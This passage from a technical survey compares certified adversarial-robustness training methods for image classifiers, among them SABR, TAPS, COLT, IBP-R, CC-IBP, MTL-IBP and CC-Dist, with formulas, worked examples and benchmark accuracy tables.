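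Mao and colleagues also found that the relationship between certified accuracy and propagation tightness, the ratio of the exact output radius to the IBP radius, depends on the perturbation radius. On MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose as tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. On MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the relationship was unclear, and networks with similar tightness could differ a lot in certified accuracy, so loosening the training helps reliably only at small radii.

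Network width also matters. Müller and colleagues repeated the λ experiment on a version of CNN7 with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, and all the trends became more pronounced. A narrow network has fewer neurons for both classifying accurately and keeping interval bounds tight, so a large box reduces its accuracy more. Choosing λ well is therefore more important for narrow networks, and the best value is probably lower.

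### Evaluation radius, training radius and small box

The small box has a radius of λ times the training radius, so a value of λ means little without that radius. The training radius is the ε used in the loss. It may be larger than the evaluation radius, which is the ε in the certificate, for example 2/255. Some recipes also run PGD in a larger box with its own radius, the attack radius.

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained their SABR network for an evaluation radius of 2/255 with a training radius of 3/255 and λ = 0.1, so its small boxes had a radius of 0.3/255. For MNIST at an evaluation radius of 0.1, they used a training radius of 0.2 and λ = 0.4. The small boxes then had a radius of 0.08, which is 40% of the training radius but 80% of the evaluation radius.

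The differences can be far larger. The SABR configuration with which Kaulen and colleagues reached 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255 has these settings:

| Quantity | Radius |
|---|---|
| Evaluation radius | 2/255 |
| Training radius | 3.1/255 |
| Attack radius | at least 5.7/255 |
| Small box | 0.037/255 |

The attack covers a box at least 150 times as wide as the small box and can end on inputs well outside the region that the verifier later checks. This does not affect the certificate, which covers exactly the full box at 2/255.

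Enlarging the attack and shrinking the box act on different parts of the loss. A stronger attack finds a point with a lower margin m, which pushes the network harder towards real robustness. A smaller λ reduces the radius r, which weakens the penalty for loose bounds. Together they produce networks with large margins at 2/255, which make it easier for a branch-and-bound verifier to prove robustness. Kaulen and colleagues compare the enlarged attack to ReLU shrinking, which Müller and colleagues used to reduce interval growth at 2/255, because both shift the emphasis towards the adversarial part of the loss.

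Increasing the training radius at a fixed λ enlarges both the attack region and the small box, so it tends to raise robustness and lower standard accuracy. A larger training radius is less useful when the evaluation radius is already large. Mao and colleagues enlarged the training radius only for MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and kept it equal to the evaluation radius in the other three settings.

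### The values in use

The table lists λ from the original SABR paper and from two later rounds of tuning. The entries for Kaulen and colleagues are ranges over three configurations per setting, which run from the one with the highest standard accuracy to the one with the highest certified accuracy.

| Setting | λ, Müller and colleagues | λ, Mao and colleagues | Training radius, Mao and colleagues | λ, Kaulen and colleagues | Training radius, Kaulen and colleagues |
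|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3/255 | 0.012–0.029 | 2.3/255–3.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 8/255 | 0.305–0.5 | 8/255–11.8/255 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/255 | 0.001–0.002 | 1.3/255–1.8/255 |

On CIFAR-10, λ is much larger at 8/255 than at 2/255 in every column, as the limits of branch-and-bound would suggest. On MNIST, a smaller box can recover little standard accuracy, because even IBP training on the full box reaches 98.87% at ε = 0.1, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training.

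The original λ for TinyImageNet, 0.4, does not fit the pattern. TinyImageNet's radius is half the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, yet its λ is four times as large. The 2026 search found much better networks with a λ at least 200 times smaller, so 0.4 was probably a poor choice for this dataset.

The agreement between Müller and colleagues and Mao and colleagues is weak evidence that their λ values are good, because Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published λ and did not look for smaller values. They raised it in steps of 0.1 if a network had a large gap between empirical and certified accuracy. This changed λ only on MNIST at 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.8. Certified accuracy there rose from 93.40% to 93.68%, and standard accuracy fell from 98.75% to 98.66%.

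Kaulen and colleagues searched much more widely, but they limited λ to between 0.001 and 0.5, which excludes the original paper's values of 0.6 and 0.7. At 8/255, the configuration with the highest certified accuracy has λ = 0.5, the upper limit, so a larger box might have done better. On TinyImageNet, two of the three configurations are at the lower limit of 0.001. At that value, the small box has a radius of about 0.0015/255, and training is very close to adversarial training with an enlarged attack.

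### How much λ matters compared with other settings

Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials for each method and benchmark, varying all the settings together. They then used fANOVA, which estimates how much of the variation in predicted performance each setting explains. For SABR, λ was among the most important settings on every benchmark, for both standard and certified accuracy. The number of attack steps and the attack radius were also highly important. Training with a radius larger than the evaluation radius also effectively shifted the balance between the two accuracies.

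Their individual configurations show how strongly these settings interact. Two of the three at 2/255 have the same λ of 0.012:

| CIFAR-10 setting | λ | Training radius | Small box | Attack steps | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.012 | 2.3/255 | 0.027/255 | 6 | 83.10 | 60.03 |
| 2/255 | 0.012 | 3.1/255 | 0.037/255 | 4 | 81.96 | 64.11 |
| 2/255 | 0.029 | 3.1/255 | 0.089/255 | 4 | 79.90 | 64.49 |
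| 8/255 | 0.305 | 11.7/255 | 3.6/255 | 1 | 59.12 | 28.68 |
| 8/255 | 0.336 | 11.8/255 | 4.0/255 | 1 | 58.12 | 31.55 |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 8/255 | 4.0/255 | 5 | 54.93 | 34.96 |

With λ fixed at 0.012, certified accuracy differs by 4.08 points. The larger training radius is a likely reason, although the learning rate and other settings changed too. Raising λ to 0.029 reduced standard accuracy by 2.06 points and increased certified accuracy by only 0.38 points. That gain is within the noise, since Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points between runs with different random seeds.

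At 8/255, the last two configurations have small boxes of almost the same size but differ by 3.41 points in certified accuracy. The lower-scoring one has the larger training radius and uses a one-step attack. A larger training radius therefore does not guarantee higher certified accuracy, and neither λ nor the absolute size of the small box determines certified accuracy by itself.

The search measured certified accuracy with CROWN and faster bounds because branch-and-bound was too slow to run on every trial. This weakens the importance scores for certified accuracy, particularly the score for λ, because the best λ depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues compared the ranking of the final SABR configurations under CROWN with their ranking under branch-and-bound. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.84 at 8/255, 0.67 at 2/255 and only 0.39 on TinyImageNet, though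 the last figure is based on seven networks. At small radii, the scores may therefore be a poor guide to how much λ matters for the accuracy that branch-and-bound can certify.

### Reading the three accuracies

If the box is too large, standard, empirical robust and certified accuracy are all low, and the last two are nearly equal. For example, the SABR network that Mao and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet with λ = 0.4 has 30.58% standard, 21.16% empirical robust and 20.96% certified accuracy, while ordinary training gives 47.96% standard accuracy. A perfect verifier could add at most 0.20 points to the certified accuracy, so any larger improvement requires training a different network. Kaulen and colleagues reached 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy with λ = 0.002 and other changes.

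If the box is too small, standard and empirical robust accuracy are high, but certified accuracy is far below them and the verifier often runs out of time. PGD training is the extreme case. Long verification times can be an early sign that the box is too small. At 2/255, where the SABR configurations have very small boxes, Kaulen and colleagues needed an average of 52 seconds per image to verify SABR networks and 7 seconds to verify IBP networks. At 8/255, where the SABR boxes are much larger, the averages were 16 seconds for SABR and 14 seconds for IBP.

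A wide gap between empirical robust and certified accuracy can come from a weak verifier as well as from a box that is too small. The retrained SABR network at 2/255 had 64.06% accuracy under attack and 46.29% certified accuracy with CROWN, but branch-and-bound closed most of that gap for the original network, which used the same λ. The final verifier should therefore be run on a few hundred images before the box is enlarged. If the gap remains, λ should go up, but steps of 0.1 are too coarse at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues use values between 0.012 and 0.029 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and only 0.001 to 0.002 for TinyImageNet.

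If standard accuracy is high but empirical robust accuracy is low, the cause is more likely to be a weak attack during training or too small a training radius than the size of the small box. Shrinking the box raised both accuracies in Müller and colleagues' experiments.

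## What other ways are there to combine attacks and bounds in training?

SABR combines an attack with interval bounds by shrinking the region that it bounds. TAPS instead bounds the full box, but only through the first layers of the network, and attacks the remaining layers. A family of simpler methods computes an adversarial loss and an IBP loss and mixes them with a fixed weight. COLT and IBP-R, which are older than SABR, already contained parts of these ideas.

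### COLT: attacks inside a relaxation

Balunovic and Vechev (2020) introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training) in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*. Its attack searches the regions that a verifier would have to cover inside the network. Training runs in stages:

1. Train the whole network with PGD on the full box.
2. Freeze the first layer and compute a region that contains every output this layer can produce for inputs in the full box.
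3. Search that region for the point with the highest loss, and train the remaining layers on it.
4. Freeze the next layer and repeat.

The region is a zonotope, a shape in which each neuron is a linear function of shared variables, so it preserves some of the dependence between neurons. In the toy network ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), the zonotope after the first layer is the line segment from (1, 0) to (3, 2), and an attack on it finds the true margin of 1. IBP would use the square with those points as opposite corners, where an attack finds a margin of −1.

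In larger networks, even a zonotope contains points that no input produces. The later layers learn to classify these points correctly too, which makes robustness easier to prove. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% standard and 60.5% certified accuracy, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% for the best concurrent method.

COLT's stages make it slow and awkward to tune, since each uses a different training radius and penalty on unstable ReLUs. According to Mao and colleagues, a four-layer network takes almost two days to train. They also point out that no gradient flows from the attack back to the frozen layers, so those layers cannot learn to produce tighter regions. The finished network therefore needs a very precise verifier, and Balunovic and Vechev (2020) warn on their code page that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

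### IBP-R: a larger attack and a penalty on unstable ReLUs

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) tried to keep COLT's accuracy without its stages in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*. Their method, IBP-R, trains all layers at once and minimises

loss at the attack point + ρ · ½ · Σ max(0, −l) · max(0, u).

The sum runs over all ReLUs, l and u are the interval bounds on a ReLU's input, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack searches a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the one the verifier will check, which pushes the network towards larger margins.

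The penalty is zero for a stable ReLU. For an unstable one, ½ · (−l) · u is the area of the triangle that a verifier using linear bounds puts around the kink. The area is 0.5 for an input interval of [−1, 1] but only 0.095 for [−0.1, 1.9], which is equally wide. The penalty therefore mainly affects ReLUs whose kink lies well inside the interval, where linear bounds are least accurate. IBP-R switches the penalty off for images on which the attack succeeds, because the network is not robust on those images and a tighter relaxation could not verify them.

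At 2/255, IBP-R certified about 1.5 points more images than COLT with almost the same standard accuracy, and it trained in less than a third of the time. At 8/255, both methods certified fewer images than plain IBP training, as the earlier comparison of propagation tightness showed. Neither method includes an interval bound on the final margins in its loss, so even a very strong penalty does not turn IBP-R into IBP training. At 8/255, branch-and-bound cannot make up for the missing bound.

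### TAPS: bounds first, then an attack

Mao and colleagues introduced TAPS in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*. Like COLT, it splits the network in two, but it trains both parts together. IBP propagates the full input box through the first part to get an interval for each neuron at the split. PGD then searches this latent box for the points that the second part classifies worst. IBP overestimates the range of the first part's outputs, PGD may underestimate the worst-case loss in the second part, and the two errors partly cancel.

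A small example shows where the gain comes from. Take an input x in [−1, 1]. The first part computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the second part computes the margin

ReLU(a + b + 3) − 1.5 · ReLU(a + b + 1).

Since a + b = |x|, the margin is 1.5 − 0.5|x|, which is never below 1. IBP gives both a and b the interval [0, 1], so the latent box contains the impossible point a = b = 1.

| Method | Lowest margin | Loss |
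|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.313 |
| IBP, then an attack on the latent box | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| IBP throughout | −1.5 | 1.701 |

The latent attack still includes the impossible point, but it evaluates the second part at one point at a time, so both ReLUs there receive the same a + b. IBP allows the two inputs to differ, which adds a second, larger error. A perfect latent attack would give a sound bound, because the latent box contains every output the first part can produce. TAPS is unsound only because PGD can fail to find the worst point.

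### Joining the two parts

Training the first part in TAPS requires knowing how the attack point would move if the latent box changed. If the attack pushes a neuron to its upper bound, lowering that bound moves the point with it. But if the attack ends in the middle of the interval, moving either bound slightly doesn't move the point, so the exact gradient is zero. When many of these gradients are zero, the first part receives little training signal.

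Mao and colleagues replace this gradient with an artificial one, which they call the gradient connector. For a point z in the interval [l, u], the share of the gradient that reaches the lower bound is

max(0, 1 − (z − l) / (c(u − l))),

and the upper bound has a mirrored formula. With c = 0.5, a point at 0.1 in the interval [0, 1] passes 80% of its gradient to the lower bound and none to the upper one. A point at exactly 0.5 passes nothing to either. With c close to 0, only points on a bound pass anything on, and with c = 1, a point near one bound also affects the opposite one. In their experiments, c = 0.5 fitted the training objective best.

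TAPS also runs a separate attack for each wrong class, because a single attack on the cross-entropy loss can miss a misclassified input. In the earlier example, the margins were 0.1 and 0.1 at point A and −0.2 and 3 at point B. Separate attacks find −0.2 for one class and 0.1 for the other, which gives a combined loss of 1.140, higher than the loss at either point. On MNIST at 0.3, when the second part had one ReLU layer, standard accuracy was 31.47% with a single attack and 97.94% with separate attacks.

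Finally, TAPS multiplies its loss by the IBP loss of the whole network, and this factor is essential. On MNIST at 0.3, the full method certified 93.62% of images. With the latent-attack loss alone, empirical robust accuracy stayed at 94.5%, but certified accuracy fell to 17.5% on the part of the test set that the verifier processed in two days. The latent attack alone leaves the second part of the network almost as hard to verify as adversarial training does.

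### Error and accuracy of TAPS

Mao and colleagues compared the loss approximations with exact worst-case losses on a small three-layer MNIST network. The mean error of TAPS was about a fifth of SABR's, and SABR's was far below IBP's. The errors of TAPS also varied less from image to image.

The accuracy gains are much less impressive. The following table gives standard and certified accuracy for CNN7, with SABR's figures from its original paper.

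| Setting | SABR | TAPS | STAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23 / 98.22 | 99.19 / 98.39 | 99.15 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 97.94 / 93.62 | 98.53 / 93.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 75.09 / 61.56 | 79.76 / 62.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 49.76 / 35.10 | 52.82 / 34.65 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85 / 20.46 | 28.34 / 20.82 | 28.98 / 22.16 |

On CIFAR-10, TAPS scores lower than SABR on both measures at both radii. Its standard accuracy at 2/255 is over four points lower, so a more exact loss did not produce a better network there. The error measurements come from a much smaller network and another dataset, and may not hold for CNN7.

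STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. It attacks the whole network and puts a small box near the attack point. It then propagates this box through the first part of the network with IBP and attacks the resulting latent box. Mao and colleagues argue that the two methods complement each other because interval errors grow with depth. SABR's single box size has to compromise between regularizing the early layers too little and the later layers too much, while TAPS reduces regularization only in the later layers. STAPS beat SABR's original certified accuracy by 1.70 points on TinyImageNet, but by only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and it was 0.48 points behind at 8/255.

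### Where to split the network

The position of the split controls how much of the network IBP covers. Mao and colleagues tried different splits of CNN7, from putting no ReLU layers in the attacked part, which is IBP training, to putting all six there.

| ReLU layers attacked | 2/255: standard | 2/255: certified | 2/255: certified by IBP alone | 8/255: standard | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
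| 0 | 67.27 | 56.14 | 53.54 | 48.15 | 34.60 |
| 1 | 70.10 | 57.48 | 41.86 | 49.76 | 35.10 |
| 2 | 70.74 | 57.39 | 40.24 | 47.28 | 33.12 |
| 3 | 71.88 | 58.23 | 34.41 | 48.76 | 33.12 |
| 4 | 72.45 | 59.47 | 31.88 | 50.19 | 34.35 |
| 5 | 75.09 | 61.56 | 24.36 | 50.20 | 33.72 |
| 6 | 75.40 | 61.11 | 24.90 | 51.03 | 34.44 |

At 2/255, the split works much like the box ratio. Attacking more layers raises standard accuracy, and a branch-and-bound verifier can certify most of the gain, while IBP alone certifies less than half as many images. A network trained with all six layers attacked still reaches 61.11% certified accuracy because the IBP factor stays in the loss.

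At 8/255, attacking one layer works best, and attacking a second lowers both accuracies. Mao and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem and have some direct evidence for it. They evaluated networks trained with different splits under every possible split. The network trained with one attacked layer always had the highest accuracy on latent attack points, even under the splits used to train the other networks. The other training runs therefore did not reach good weights for their own objectives. This resembles the paradox of certified training, where tighter bounds also made optimisation harder.

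TAPS needs a lot of computation to get these results. A run on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 39 hours. On TinyImageNet, attacking two ReLU layers instead of one increased the time from 3.5 to 10.9 days but only raised certified accuracy from 20.82% to 20.84%.

### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed that the particular way of mixing matters little, as long as one parameter can move the loss all the way from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. They call such a family of losses expressive. With a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, the definition requires that

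- the loss equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1,
- it lies between those two losses for every α,
- it changes continuously with α and increases as α rises.

SABR meets these conditions if α is the box ratio λ. The small box is the attack point at λ = 0 and the full box at λ = 1, and the boxes in between are nested. For example, if the full box is [−1, 1] and the attack ends at 0.2, the small box is [−0.05, 0.45] at λ = 0.25 and [−0.8, 1] at λ = 0.9. Interval bounds cannot tighten when the box grows, so the loss cannot fall as λ rises. The loss is also continuous in λ because clipping, linear layers and ReLUs are continuous.

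The proof covers SABR without ReLU shrinking. Shrinking can push the loss below its value at the attack point, which violates the second condition. Varying the split position in TAPS does not satisfy the definition either, because the split moves by whole layers, which makes the loss jump.

### Three ways to weight an attack against a bound

De Palma and colleagues tested their idea with three very simple losses. In these losses, m are the margins at the attack point, b are the IBP lower bounds on the margins over the full box, and L is the cross-entropy loss.

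- CC-IBP mixes the margins: L((1 − α)m + αb).
- MTL-IBP mixes the losses: (1 − α)L(m) + αL(b).
- Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which gives L(m)^(1−α) · L(b)^α.

Consider an image with two classes, an adversarial margin of 1 and an IBP margin of −8. The adversarial loss is 0.313 and the IBP loss is 8.000. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP mixes the margins to 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1, and the loss at that margin is ln(1 + e^−0.1) = 0.644. MTL-IBP gives 0.9 · 0.313 + 0.1 · 8.000 = 1.082. Exp-IBP gives 0.313^0.9 · 8.000^0.1 = 0.433. The same α can therefore mean quite different things:

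| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.390 | 0.324 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 1.082 | 0.433 |
| 0.5 | 3.530 | 4.157 | 1.583 |

De Palma and colleagues prove that MTL-IBP is never below either of the other two, for any number of classes.

The slopes of the losses matter more for training than their values. At α = 0.1 in this example, the IBP margin accounts for 10% of the total slope with CC-IBP, 29% with MTL-IBP and 1.6% with Exp-IBP. The share is largest with MTL-IBP because a large IBP loss keeps its full slope even when the network already resists the attack. If the adversarial margin is 5 and the IBP margin is −4, MTL-IBP pushes the IBP margin up about 60 times as strongly as CC-IBP does.

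The best values of α differ accordingly. At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues chose 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, they chose 0.5 for all three.

At 2/255, they also ran the attack in a larger box of radius 4.2/255, as in IBP-R, but computed the bounds for the original box. The losses are then no longer guaranteed to be expressive, because an attack point outside the original box could have a higher loss than the bound. This should be rare in practice, because the bounds are so loose that IBP alone certified 0.00% of images for the CC-IBP and MTL-IBP networks at 2/255.

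The resulting networks beat most earlier ones. The table gives standard and certified accuracy. ImageNet64 is the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Setting | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.09 / 63.78 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 80.61 / 61.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 53.97 / 35.04 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 38.61 / 26.39 | 37.56 / 26.09 | 38.71 / 26.18 |
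| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 19.62 / 11.87 | 20.15 / 12.13 | 22.73 / 13.30 |

On ImageNet64, the best earlier certified accuracy was SortNet's 9.54%. De Palma and colleagues tuned these networks on the evaluation images, as most earlier papers had done, so the figures are probably slightly too high. At 8/255, the differences between the three losses are also within the variation between runs. Four CC-IBP runs had a standard deviation of 0.29 points in certified accuracy.

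The formula only partly explains these results. Fan and Li had tested an MTL-IBP loss with equal weights in 2021, using staged training like COLT's. At 8/255, IBP certified 26.22% of images for their network and about 34.6% for the later MTL-IBP network with the same α. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages and to the initialisation and regularisation that Shi and colleagues developed.

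### How sensitive the results are to α

De Palma and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks over a range of α and tested them on the first 1,000 test images. Standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose. The share certified by IBP alone usually rose, with exceptions for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Certified accuracy under branch-and-bound could rise and then fall, as it does when the box ratio changes in SABR.

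The useful range was much narrower for some losses than for others. At 2/255, MTL-IBP worked best somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, while Exp-IBP gave good results only very close to 0.1. All three losses did best around 0.5 at 8/255, where branch-and-bound proves little more than IBP can. For the CC-IBP networks in the table above, branch-and-bound raised certified accuracy by 1.25 points at 8/255 and 11.41 points at 2/255, compared with using only IBP and linear bounds.

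### A closer loss need not give a better network

Müller et al. and Mao et al. motivated SABR and TAPS, respectively, by arguing that training should approximate the true worst-case loss as closely as possible. To test this, De Palma et al. trained on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and held out the rest. They could not compute CNN7's worst-case loss exactly, so they obtained a fairly tight upper bound by running branch-and-bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 held-out images.

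For each method, they chose one α that gave the lowest sum of the standard loss and the branch-and-bound loss, and another whose training loss most closely matched the branch-and-bound loss. They then retrained on all the training images and measured accuracy on the test set.

| Radius | Method | α, lowest sum of losses | Standard / certified | α, closest match | Standard / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
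| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95 / 63.70 | 0.003 | 81.93 / 61.12 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26 / 63.33 | 0.003 | 79.86 / 62.43 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69 / 63.33 | 0.003 | 81.48 / 60.01 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62 / 35.11 | 0.7 | 51.45 / 35.29 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23 / 33.47 | 0.7 | 51.95 / 35.01 |

At 2/255, with all three methods, the networks whose training loss was closest to the branch-and-bound loss had lower certified accuracy than networks trained on a higher loss. The higher loss probably helped because the extra pressure on the bounds made verification easier. The branch-and-bound loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, so the higher training loss certainly overestimated the true loss on average.

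The results at 8/255 are harder to interpret. When the CC-IBP and SABR losses were below the branch-and-bound loss, the networks had higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy, by a margin that ranged from slight to clear. Those networks count as better if the two accuracies are added with equal weight, but someone who cares only about certificates would choose the networks whose loss was closer to the branch-and-bound loss. The experiment still refutes the idea that the most exact loss is always the best target, and it helps explain why TAPS gained so little from its small error.

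### Mixing by region, by layer or by loss

The methods differ in where they put the attack and the bounds. The next table gives training times for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from Mao and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues. The times come from different graphics cards, and the COLT and IBP-R networks are smaller than CNN7.

| Method | The attack searches | The bounds cover | Main setting | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
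| COLT | zonotope after the frozen layers | full box, frozen layers | stage of training | 9.7 |
| IBP-R | enlarged box | enlarged box, unstable ReLUs only | penalty weight | 1.6 |
| SABR | full box | small box, all layers | box ratio | 7.3 |
| TAPS | latent box | full box, first layers* | split position | 7.5 |
| STAPS | full box, then latent box | small box, first layers* | box ratio and split | 13.5 |
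| CC-IBP | full box | full box, all layers | α | 4.8 |
| MTL-IBP | full box | full box, all layers | α | 4.7 |

*The IBP factor in the loss also carries bounds through the remaining layers.

Mixing by layer gives the coarsest control, since CNN7 has only seven split positions, and it requires the gradient connector and a separate attack for each wrong class. Mixing by region or by loss needs neither and allows the mix to be set anywhere between 0 and 1. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP train faster because of their attack, not because of how they mix. At 8/255 they use one attack step. When CC-IBP used eight, as SABR does, training took 7.8 hours.

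### Does a small box do anything that a weighted sum does not?

In the toy network ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), SABR and CC-IBP have the same loss when λ = α. SABR's small box gives a lower bound of 1 − 2λ on the margin, while CC-IBP mixes the adversarial margin of 1 with the full-box bound of −1 to get 1 − 2α. In the variant with an adjustable weight v, their gradients are also identical when λ = α.

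SABR and CC-IBP differ once ReLUs change state. In an earlier example, the margin was 1 − 0.5 · ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5), and PGD misses an adversarial example at x = −1 if it starts at a positive x. SABR's small box then lies around positive inputs, where the second ReLU is off, so the loss doesn't push down that ReLU's weight of 3. CC-IBP computes its bound over the full box, where that ReLU can switch on, so every training step reduces the weight a little. However, a small box creates less interval error, because ReLUs that are stable near the attack point add none.

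These differences have little visible effect on accuracy. In the validation experiment at 2/255, the networks with the lowest sum of losses are within 0.69 points of each other in standard accuracy and 0.37 points in certified accuracy. At 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP have nearly identical accuracies. CC-IBP has lower standard and higher certified accuracy, but it also used a larger α.

On TinyImageNet, the original papers seemed to show a large advantage for weighted sums. De Palma and colleagues therefore retuned SABR themselves, with the same settings as CC-IBP:

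| Setting | SABR, original | SABR, retuned | CC-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85 / 20.46 | 38.68 / 25.85 | 38.61 / 26.39 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | – | 20.33 / 12.39 | 19.62 / 11.87 |

Lowering λ from 0.4 to 0.01 and increasing the penalty on large weights raised SABR's standard accuracy by 9.83 points and its certified accuracy by 5.39 points. Nearly all of CC-IBP's apparent advantage came from tuning. Mao and colleagues later retrained these methods under the same conditions in CTBENCH, which a later section covers.

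A further result casts doubt on Müller and colleagues' original explanation of why SABR works, which was that the small box is a part of the full box likely to contain the worst input. In the validation experiment at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues ran SABR with a training radius of 4.2/255 and λ = 0.01, which gave a small box of radius 0.042/255. If the attack moves even one coordinate by more than about 2.1/255, the whole small box lies outside the region that the verifier checks. The network still reached 79.69% standard and 63.33% certified accuracy, both slightly higher than the original SABR's. De Palma and colleagues conclude that SABR works because its loss is expressive, not because it selects the right part of the full box.

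That conclusion is reasonable but not proven. The experiments used one architecture and mostly single runs, and none compared SABR with a loss that selects regions equally well without being expressive. Still, accuracies on these benchmarks are similar, so there is no clear evidence that the small box achieves anything a well-tuned weighted sum cannot.

The attack, however, is as necessary in CC-IBP as in SABR, at least at small radii. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attack point in CC-IBP with the original image at 2/255, certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 38.80%, even though they raised α to make the network easier to verify. A one-step attack restored it to 62.94%. At 8/255, where the interval bounds carry much more weight, removing the attack lowered certified accuracy by only 2.06 points, to 33.21%, and raised standard accuracy from 53.71% to 57.95%.

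## Can an adversarially trained teacher improve a certifiable network?

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to reproduce the outputs or internal values of an already trained teacher network. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and its values serve as training targets alongside the correct labels or instead of them.

CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the two certified training methods of 2026, add a teacher to CC-IBP and MTL-IBP respectively. Distillation often uses a teacher larger than the student, but here both are CNN7 networks, and the teacher's advantage comes from adversarial training. Because such a teacher is almost impossible to certify, both methods keep an IBP term in the student's loss.

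### CC-Dist: matching the teacher's features

De Palma introduced CC-Dist in February 2026. It compares the two networks at their last hidden layer, whose 512 outputs serve as features. Let h(x) be the student's features and t(x) the teacher's. The student's features should stay close to the teacher's wherever an attacker moves the image, so the ideal quantity to minimise is the worst-case feature distance

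max over x′ in the full box of Σᵢ (hᵢ(x′) − tᵢ(x))².

The teacher sees only the unperturbed image x, so the target is the same for every x′. Like the worst-case loss, this maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so CC-Dist again uses an attack and interval bounds:

- The distance at the attack point x*, Σᵢ (hᵢ(x*) − tᵢ(x))², is a lower bound.
- IBP gives an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for each student feature over the full box. The value in that interval farthest from tᵢ(x) is always one of the two ends, so Σᵢ max{(lᵢ − tᵢ(x))², (uᵢ − tᵢ(x))²} is an upper bound.

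CC-Dist combines the two by shrinking each interval towards the attack point and applying the upper-bound formula to the result. The shrunken interval runs from (1 − α)hᵢ(x*) + αlᵢ to (1 − α)hᵢ(x*) + αuᵢ. Setting α = 0 gives the lower bound and α = 1 the upper bound, and De Palma proves that the value rises continuously in between.

Suppose the teacher's value for one feature is 2, the student's value at the attack point is 1.5, and the IBP interval is [0, 6]. The worst-case squared distance from the teacher's value then has a lower bound of 0.25, from the attack point, and an upper bound of 16, from the far end of the interval. With α = 0.01, the interval shrinks to [1.485, 1.545] and the largest squared distance is 0.27. With α = 0.5, the interval is [0.75, 3.75] and the largest squared distance is 3.06. A small α therefore mainly moves the student's value at the attack point towards the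 teacher's, while a large α also strongly penalizes a wide interval.

The full loss is the CC-IBP loss plus 5/512 times this feature distance, which is five times the average squared distance per feature. Both parts use the same α. Because the last layer is linear, interval arithmetic on the shrunken feature intervals gives exactly the mixed margins of CC-IBP, so both parts act on the same intervals.

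De Palma trained six networks per setting with and without the teacher, using the same code. The table gives the means.

| Setting | Standard, CC-IBP → CC-Dist | AutoAttack, CC-IBP → CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP → CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 → 81.59 | 69.03 → 70.62 | 63.51 → 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 → 55.18 | 36.06 → 36.40 | 34.89 → 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 → 43.86 | 30.00 → 32.30 | 26.45 → 27.61 |
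| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 → 28.62 | 16.75 → 18.35 | 13.56 → 14.12 |

All the gains are larger than the uncertainty between runs except the two robustness gains at 8/255. Because the runs were repeated, which is rare in this literature, these results are better evidence than most of the single-run comparisons in earlier sections.

The improvement over older published results is larger, but only part of it comes from the teacher. On TinyImageNet, CC-IBP's standard accuracy rose from 38.61% in its original paper to 43.86%, and roughly half of that rise comes from lowering α from 0.01 to 0.003.

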